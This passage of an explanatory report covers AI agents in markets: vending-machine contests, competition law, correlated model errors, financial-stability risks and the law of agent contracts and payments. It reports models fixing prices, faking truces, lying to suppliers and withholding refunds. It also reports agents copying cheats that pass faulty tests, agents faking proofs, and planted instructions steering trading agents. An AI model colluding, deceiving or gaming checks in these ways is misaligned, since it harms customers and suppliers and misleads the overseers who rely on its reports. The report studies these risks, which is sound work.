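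The numbers in the vending-machine example come from the July round. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that the sellers bought at $1.50. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, recounts that when Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. According to TechFeed, Opus accused Sol of manipulation and then matched the lower price, and Sol asked the simulation's management to punish Opus. Opus later rejected another price floor because it might violate US antitrust law, but also proposed that the sellers divide up the products. In one truce offer, Opus planned to appear cooperative while still undercutting on the most profitable items.

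Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its games, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won.

TechRepublic also mistakenly gives Opus 5 a final balance of $11,182 in competition. That figure is its average when it ran a machine alone, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists as $11,181.87. TechFeed puts the balances in the July Arena round at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

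By September the cartels had disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that it had been paying about 21% less than it really had.

| Model | Price agreements | Customers and suppliers |
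|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel of all four sellers | Promised a $3.50 refund and never sent it; lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels and threatened price wars | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games | Lied to a supplier about a rival quote |
| GPT-5.5 | Declined every offer in those five games | Paid refunds; quoted real prices to suppliers |
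| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games; broke 11 truces | Paid $8.54 in refunds; invented rival quotes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed the $2.15 floor and undercut it; broke two truces | Paid $655 in refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about thirty times | Refused refunds; lied to suppliers |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Refused most refunds; lied to suppliers and rivals |

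Agents could succeed without misconduct. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting accurate prices to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, has the highest balance in the single-agent test, at about $15,500. The September models ended their games with about $8,900 each on average, compared with about $5,900 for the July models. The September models were newer and may have been better at running a shop, so the difference does not show that collusion lost money. But the July cartels broke down too often to have earned their members much.

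### Does a simulated cartel count?

The models often identified their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. A model that acts dishonestly in a simulation may therefore still be honest in a real business. Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, replies that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a test from a real business, according to TechFeed.

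The same doubt applies to good behaviour. Opus 4.8 declined one price agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules". If the risk of a penalty built into the game led it to decline, it might accept a similar agreement when nobody appeared to be watching.

A second objection is that the instructions encouraged misconduct. Claude World reports that the prompt told Opus 4.6 to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and that in the July round management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never stepped in. A company with good legal advice would give its agent better instructions. But real owners also ask for profit, and Opus 5.5's refusals show that a model can pursue a high balance without joining a cartel. The GPT-4 pricing agents had a much milder prompt and still kept prices high.

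The Arena results are good evidence that some models will fix prices when it is profitable and nobody stops them, and that their willingness to do so varies greatly between models released a few months apart. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a business that forbids it. Each round has only a handful of games, and the models face different opponents each time. An obvious next test is to add one line to the prompt forbidding agreements with competitors and count the cartels again.

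### What competition law prohibits

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a case under it requires an agreement. Firms that keep prices high only by watching one another do not violate section 1. The Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993) that this practice, called tacit collusion, is not in itself unlawful.

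An agreement between competitors on price is itself an offence, and it can be a crime. If managers at three companies had exchanged the July emails, they would have broken the law when they accepted the $2.15 floor, and Sol's betrayal would have been no defence. An offer that nobody accepts falls outside section 1, but the Federal Trade Commission can pursue it as an unfair method of competition.

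European Union law can apply even when firms have made no agreement, because Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. In the *Eturas* case (2016), a booking platform sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting. A firm could face a similar claim if its agent received a price-fixing email and complied without objecting. A court would first have to decide whether the firm counts as knowing what its agent has read.

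EU law still allows a firm to adapt independently to its competitors' prices. The GPT-4 agents only watched prices and responded to them, so their conduct would probably be lawful in both the US and the EU, even though their customers paid nearly as much as they would have paid a cartel.

Neither the European Commission nor the US Justice Department accepts that software excuses its owner. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee working under the firm's direction. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," in remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues. US prosecutors would still have to prove an agreement, and it is unsettled how a court would find one if two agents made it without anyone at either company knowing.

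### New rules on pricing software

Lawmakers have so far focused on competitors that share software. A California law passed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026 covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods used by two or more firms that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring another firm to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Pricing agents that two shops rent from the same provider could meet the definition, but sharing a provider would not be enough to break the law.

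New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies to residential landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that pools data from several landlords. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, which makes such software. The settlement would stop RealPage's software from using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and would require any private data used to train the company's models to be at least a year old.

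These measures make it harder for competitors to coordinate through a shared supplier, but they do not prohibit two separate agents from reaching high prices by reading each other's public prices. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing programs with certain properties, such as punishing a competitor's price cut. A regulator could test a program by feeding it invented price histories and seeing how it responds. With language models, the regulator would have to test each firm's exact prompt as well as the model, since a few harmless-looking words in the prompt substantially changed GPT-4's prices.

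TechRepublic recommends that companies explicitly forbid their agents to coordinate prices and have people review large price changes. These measures would help against cartels formed by email, but less against tacit collusion, because a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a high price reflects demand, a mistake or a competitor choosing not to undercut it.

### When buyers agree on a cap

Buyers can fix prices too, and American and European competition law covers agreements between competing firms on what they will pay. If the three vending-machine owners' agents agreed to offer their supplier no more than $1.30 a bottle, they would be forming a buyers' cartel. Joint purchasing can be lawful, for example when small shops openly combine their orders to get a bulk discount, but a secret cap on what each shop will pay separately is much harder to defend.

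In Hadfield and Koh's account of biased recommendations, an agent serving many consumers could push the price of a $95 product down to $85 by refusing to recommend it at the higher price. EU law on anticompetitive agreements applies to businesses, not to people buying for themselves. The agent's provider is a business, but it could probably set such a policy for its own users unless it were so dominant that the policy counted as an abuse of its power. Two competing providers that agreed on the same $85 limit would look much more like a cartel.

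Such a cap has the same weakness as a seller's price floor. A user who values the product at $100 can gain $5 by buying it herself at $95, while other users' refusal to pay that much still pushes down the price of her next purchase. If enough users do this, the seller has no reason to cut the price. The provider can limit the problem by applying the cap to every purchase its agents make. It also has to know the seller's costs, because if the product costs $90 to make, an $85 cap prevents the sale, and each user loses the $5 she would have gained by paying $95.

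## How shared errors and bad conduct spread between agents

Agents can push a price the wrong way without agreeing to. Copies of one model can make the same mistakes, and like the shopping agents' biases, these do not cancel out the way independent mistakes do. The more closely the agents' mistakes are correlated, the more error remains.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

Suppose *n* agents each estimate a price, with a typical error of *s* that is as likely to be too high as too low. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the agents' average error is:

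*s*²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*]

The square root of this is the typical size of the average's error. If a million agents make independent errors of about $10 each, their average is off by about one cent. If the correlation *r* between their errors is only 0.1, their average is off by about $3.16, the same as for ten independent agents, and adding another million agents barely reduces the error.

### How alike the models are

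Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87 per cent for legal questions. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong answers that would fool people too, but a shared error does the same damage to a market price whatever its source.

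Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used randomly chosen models to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview, but with the models about 20 per cent got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, since a poor candidate should rank low everywhere.

Models also make similar choices when there is no right answer. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some had no reason to match anyone else's answer, and others would earn a reward only if their answer differed from a partner's.

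| Chance that two answers match | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 4% |

The models correctly tried to pick something obscure, but often picked the same thing. That would be a problem for agents trying to avoid a crowded road or sell a share before everyone else does.

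A market can correct some of this by itself. If every agent picks the same haulier, for instance, the haulier can raise its price or run out of lorries, and some agents will go elsewhere. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to the agents' choices. It reports extreme agreement among the agents on the first day, but whether that agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions.

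In financial markets, agreement between agents can help or harm. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining trades were correlated across models, and more so among more capable ones. Averaging over any number of models would leave about half the variance, which in the earlier example means an error of roughly $7 instead of $10. Some of these remaining trades, however, may be sensible responses to risk rather than mistakes.

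Ross and colleagues put three models, one at a time, into a simulated market for a single share. When the agents had accurate information, prices followed the share's true value more closely as agents replaced random traders. The opposite happened when every agent read comments claiming that the official estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI traders, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested whether models obey planted instructions.

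### The 2010 Flash Crash

The best-known case of automated traders destabilising a market involved software much simpler than AI agents. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. An inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to a large investor's sale of 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

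The investor's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

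Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun found in 2017 that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell in the 2010 flash crash. These traders held contracts only briefly, so they could not absorb the large sale that day. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he intended to cancel. US authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash, but how much they contributed is still disputed.

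The 2010 crash grew out of trading rules that reacted to one another faster than people could step in, and it did not require a shared misreading of the news. A language-model agent that follows a fixed selling rule could take part in the same kind of loop, even though it could read the news and question a strange price, which the 2010 program could not.

### What central banks and regulators fear

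The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) examined AI in the financial system, and the Bank was one of several authorities to identify herding and reliance on a few providers as risks. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) said that firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. Its Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was also running simulations and planned to test for herding.

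In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called on financial institutions to build safeguards against AI risks (PYMNTS, *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board*, 2026). Later that month Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that trading agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*) and thought it unrealistic to have a person check everything such agents do.

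By November the Bank's committee was warning that agents could put pressure on liquidity, the ready supply of cash and willing buyers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same month Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents might move deposits faster than banks could respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

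Bank runs differ from mispriced shares because a perfectly accurate agent has good reason to join a run once other agents start withdrawing. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if enough customers withdraw at once. Better models would therefore cause fewer false alarms but would not stop a run that had already begun.

These are warnings about what could happen, and none of them describes a crash or a bank run that AI agents have caused.

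### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also become more alike by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating this way, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by breaking the instructions and writing code that returned the answer the test expected.

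Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file showing their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer in one experiment rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw those cheats cheated too.

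Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, because Vaid planted only the original cheater in each network and did not randomly assign the later ones.

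Agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission to copy the cheat, but the cheat also showed them the only kind of code that could pass. In a separate experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label mattered. The 68 per cent that still cheated may have done so because they had learned from the example how to pass.

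Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. However, it lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending-machine contest, so it is not honest in general.

Cheating has spread in less controlled settings too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found it could make an unproven claim trivially true by redefining mathematical symbols. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. In a separate incident, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. But those agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

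A marketplace could spread misconduct much as Vaid's shared file did. Suppose a platform automatically approves a listing with an invented award, and other sellers' agents read the most successful listings before writing their own. They would see that the method works and that the platform appears to allow it. But sellers can still make sales honestly, whereas Vaid's agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating. Rival shops also use different models and try to hide their methods. Competition could make the problem worse, though, because a seller can lose customers to a rival that cheats, while Vaid's agents lost nothing when a teammate cheated.

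### When machines make more machines

A harmful trait can spread without imitation if the agents that have it multiply faster. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which machines use a fixed supply of electricity to produce consumer goods and copies of themselves. Each machine's software determines how it splits its output between the two, and its copies inherit that software.

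Suppose each machine has enough electricity to produce three units of output. An efficient machine makes one copy, which replaces it, and two units of goods for people. A faulty machine makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the two apart, both get the same electricity, and the number of faulty machines grows by 10 per cent each generation. As machines multiply, each gets less electricity. In the only stable outcome, each machine makes only its own replacement, and people get nothing.

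If buyers could read the software perfectly, they could refuse to pay for the copies that faulty machines make. Firms would then give those machines less electricity, and the machines would die out. Ely and Szentes show that almost perfect information about the software is not enough to eliminate them.

Suppose buyers see how many copies a machine made, but the count can be off by up to 0.1, with larger errors steadily rarer. Buyers know a machine is faulty only if the count exceeds 1.1. Machines that make 1.01 copies increase in number by 1 per cent each generation, but buyers catch only 0.5 per cent of them. Even if buyers destroy all the copies of every machine they catch, this kind of machine still spreads. Machines that make 1.001 copies increase a tenth as fast, but buyers catch them only a hundredth as often.

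This depends on large measurement errors being rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01-copy machine 5 per cent of the time, and it would die out. The model also assumes that people can control a machine's electricity but can't change its software, that buyers never combine the records of several generations, and that no regulator inspects or recalls machines. Today's shopping agents don't build copies of themselves, so the model applies more closely to a future in which AI systems produce much of the equipment and software that run other AI systems. The model gives no estimate of how long the collapse would take.

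### Mixed models, speed limits and trading halts

Using a wider mix of models may only partly reduce shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated agents managing investments for many clients. When one provider had about 80 per cent of chatbot use, as now, the agents' opinions were about as varied as those of two independent investors. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise that only to the equivalent of about 3.5 investors, because the models themselves produce similar opinions.

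In Kohli's simulation, diversifying providers did almost nothing to reduce market-wide selling. The agents' differing opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the large sell-offs came from automatic rules that cut risk when prices became volatile. The market in Ross and colleagues' study had only one share, so opinions could move the whole market. Kohli's agents were equations, not language models, so the simulation's result depends heavily on the rules they followed.

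A mix of models limits the damage when one provider fails. When false information reached only the provider serving 80 per cent of agents, the market fell by about 1.05 per cent. When it reached only one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19 per cent. But individual users have little reason to choose a less accurate model for the sake of diversity. If a million agents used a model with a typical error of $12 and a correlation of 0.05 between their errors, their average error would be $2.68, compared with $3.16 for the model with a typical error of $10, but each user would have a worse agent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue more broadly that relying on one algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose.

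Limits on speed and volume did much better in Kohli's simulation. Giving agents different selling thresholds, spreading their trades over time and adding a brake on their participation together reduced extreme sell-offs by 63 per cent, at no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10 per cent of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without these measures and by 2.5 with them. But how well a limit works depends on its design. The selling program in 2010 was limited to a share of trading volume, so its limit loosened as other programs traded faster.

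A trading halt gives people time to spot an error and buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause did in 2010. It helps less when agents share a false belief, because they may start selling again as soon as trading resumes. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that halts can also backfire if traders rush to sell before one begins. Freezing bank withdrawals has worse drawbacks, because customers couldn't pay their bills and might think the bank was failing.

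Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more permanent barrier. Agents would trade with one another in their own currency, and people would oversee its exchange for ordinary money. This could keep a crash among agents from spreading to the wider economy, but only if most of the agents' trade stayed behind the barrier.

None of these measures would stop agents from copying a cheat. To prevent that, Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before the work is accepted. In one experiment, after an honest agent had warned about a cheat, 20 per cent of agents copied it if it was unlabelled, and 82 per cent copied it if the system had already accepted it.

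## When a contract or payment made by an agent binds its user

When an agent buys the wrong thing, through its own error or one it copied, someone has to pay for it. Suppose a user lets her agent spend up to $600 on a washing machine, and it orders one for $640 from an honest shop. Contract law determines whether she owes the shop the price, and payment law whether her bank has to return the money, so the answers can differ.

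### Tool or representative

Lawyers have two ways to connect the order to the user. The first treats the agent as a tool, so an order from her software counts as if she had typed it herself, and she owes $640.

The second treats the agent like a human representative, who can bind the person he acts for only if he has authority. He has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes she wants, given what she has told him. He has apparent authority if something she said or did leads the shop to reasonably believe he may act for her. Here the agent had no actual authority to spend more than $600, so the user owes the money only if she gave the shop reason to think it did, or if she learns of the overspending and keeps the machine anyway. A shop that had checked a signed mandate containing the limit could hardly claim it was misled.

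Agency law does not fit software neatly because it assumes that two persons have agreed to the relationship. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law US courts often follow, took the view in 2006 that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense and is only an instrument of its user.

A human agent also owes his principal duties, which the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) lists as loyalty, obedience, disclosure, care and confidentiality. If the agent overspends, the principal can sue him. If the principal refuses to pay, the shop can sue the agent for claiming authority he lacked. Software owes no duties and has nothing to pay damages with, so neither the principal nor the shop can sue it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) quotes the law firm Gamma Law as saying the problem with agents' wallets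 is that "they can move money without becoming legally responsible".

The provider is a company, so it can be a legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) advises providers to consider whether they are acting as legal agents, because they would then owe fiduciary duties. A legal agent with a conflict of interest usually has to disclose it and get the principal's informed consent. If a provider were the user's legal agent and earned commission from a shop, it would therefore usually have to tell the user. This gives the provider a reason to deny in its terms that it is the user's agent.

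### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The main American statute on automated contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls contracting software an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe such software as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

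Section 14 contains the central rule. In the version published by the Massachusetts General Court, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person and an electronic agent can also form one. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

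Under Section 14, the user can't escape the contract merely because no human approved the order. The section doesn't settle what happens when the agent exceeds its instructions.

Section 10 gives some relief for mistakes. If a person orders ten washing machines instead of one from a shop's automated system, and the system gave her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel. She must tell the shop promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. But this right covers only errors that people make themselves. If her own agent mistakenly orders ten machines, the comments say she must rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually harder to use.

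The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset limits. They also foresaw software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition if such software arrived.

### The UN model law and unexpected results

The newer Model Law on Automated Contracting deals directly with software whose output nobody can fully predict. The United Nations' commission on trade law adopted it in July 2024 and later published a guide to it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The UN General Assembly recommended the law to all states in December 2024, but it has no force in a country until the legislature enacts it.

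Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to a person under whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to whoever used the system to perform it. To identify that user, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user cannot avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected. Article 7 leaves agency law in place and doesn't affect any claim the user may have against the provider.

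Article 8, which countries can leave out, offers a way out of some unexpected results. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the shop never saw the $600 limit, it has no reason to be suspicious of a $640 price, and the order binds the user. If the agent offered $6,400 for the same machine, the user could probably refuse to pay.

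The article can also protect sellers. In December 2023 a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to "agree" to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. He plainly knew that the dealer did not expect this. The customers who bought metal cubes below cost from Anthropic's AI shopkeeper had no warning that the company did not expect those prices, so those sales would stand.

Article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a shop could put a waiver in its terms, and the buyer's agent might accept them without telling her. Consumer law could make such a waiver unenforceable.

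European lawyers are working on similar rules. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put in their contracts, but the institute had not approved them as of the May version.

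### *Quoine v B2C2*

The second condition in Article 8 depends on what a party knew. In 2020, Singapore's highest court had to decide how to judge what a party knew when programs had traded with each other at an absurd price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using its own program. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. Quoine's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying the cryptocurrency ether for them at whatever price was available. B2C2's program had a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few offers to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times their market value.

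Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. A program cannot know anything in the legal sense, so the court considered what its programmer knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. The majority found that when he set the fallback price, he neither knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept it nor intended to exploit such a mistake. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

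One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Article 8's "should have known" test is closer to his view and might have produced the opposite result.

The majority's method works for a program that follows fixed rules, as both programs did. An AI agent may have no fallback price set by a person. The engineers who built it do not know about the trade, and its user may have written only "get a good price". The agent may also write, before accepting, that the other side has probably made a mistake, and a court would then have to decide whether the user counts as knowing this. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine the state of mind behind an automated action but left the matter to judges.

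### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

A firm can also be responsible for what its software tells a customer. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to give him the reduction.

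The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

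The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had carelessly given Moffatt false information, which Moffatt relied on. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had changed the contract, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a shop whose AI agent wrongly tells a buyer that a machine is 60 centimetres wide.

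### Court decisions since 2025

The clearest recent decision came in Amazon's case against Perplexity, where the court treated the shopping agent as the user's tool under an anti-hacking law. The court did not decide whether the user would have to pay for a purchase she had not wanted.

A case against Workday, which makes hiring software, suggests that agency law may be relevant. PYMNTS says the case allowed job applicants' discrimination claims to proceed because the company's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers. But in the 2024 ruling, the possible agent was Workday, to which employers had delegated part of their hiring. This makes the case more useful here, because a company can owe duties and pay damages. However, the case concerned anti-discrimination law and a screening tool, not a purchase by a language-model agent.

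More direct tests may follow, since lawyers in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents in financial transactions to lead to litigation.

### What counts as an authorised payment

US law has separate rules for credit cards and for debit cards, which Regulation E covers along with other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The text in BankersOnline's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and without benefit to her. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the person who made it her card or login, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. If she lends her card to a cousin to buy a $50 jacket and he spends $500, the bank doesn't have to refund her.

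*§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), limits "person" to human beings and organisations, so an AI agent does not count as one. The washing-machine payment was therefore made either by the user, with the agent as her tool, or by the provider, to which she gave her card. Either way, she has no right to a refund just because her agent spent $640.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by Goodwin, a law firm that advises financial technology companies, treats the legal position between users and banks as largely settled for this reason. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, considers it uncertain. The wording supports Goodwin's view when an agent merely exceeds its instructions. It is less clear when an outsider has taken control of the agent, because the user never gave that person her card.

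A consumer's loss from an unauthorised debit payment is limited to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it, and to $500 if she takes longer but reports it within 60 days. After that there is no limit. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

For credit cards, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) treats a payment as authorised if the person making it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". According to Goodwin, this arguably includes an agent that exceeds its limits. If the use is unauthorised, the consumer can lose at most $50, and card networks often waive even that. The networks' rules may let the card's issuer pass the loss to the merchant's side, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

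Businesses have less protection. A firm and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for wire transfers. If the bank follows it in good faith, the firm is generally liable for a payment even if nobody at the firm authorised it.

In Britain, whether a payment binds the payer depends on whether she consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. Coyle (2026) explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that consumers usually consent by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods. If the law required that security check and the bank skipped it, the bank generally has to refund the payment. The British rules came from an EU directive, so EU law uses the same basic test.

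### When the seller deceives the agent

Fraud protections are written for human victims. Suppose a fake shop tricks a consumer into revealing her login and then takes money from her account. The CFPB's guidance, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), treats the transfer as unauthorised because she was deceived into giving up the login. The same reasoning should apply if the shop tricks her agent into revealing it, though the guidance discusses only consumers. If the shop instead tricks the agent into sending the money, the guidance is much less help, because the shop never used her login.

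British banks often have to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. Coyle points out that these rules depend on human ideas such as deception and reasonable care. When a seller deceives an agent, the customer may have exercised no judgement, and it is unclear whether she qualifies for reimbursement.

### What a card dispute covers

A buyer can dispute some credit-card purchases even if the payment was authorised. US law gives her two ways to do this, which Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* treats as independent. She can report a billing error, which includes goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If she has a claim against the shop, she can also raise it against the card's issuer, subject to limits such as first trying to resolve it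 with the shop. A buyer who pays by debit card has no equivalent federal right for ordinary complaints about goods, so she depends more on the card network's own rules.

Neither route helps her if the machine works and matches its description but is not the one she asked for. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so she has no claim against it to raise with the card's issuer. She might refuse the delivery and argue that she never accepted the goods. Goodwin warns that buyers who merely dislike an agent's choice have a reason to make this argument, and that merchants usually bear the loss when it succeeds. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that pass the risk to the agent's provider, but small ones seldom can.

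Buyers in Britain and the EU have a simpler remedy for many goods bought online, because they can usually cancel the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. This right does not cover flights or hotel rooms booked for specific dates, so it would do little to help the family whose agent booked a $5,000 trip for the wrong weekend.

### Authorised, delivered and wrong

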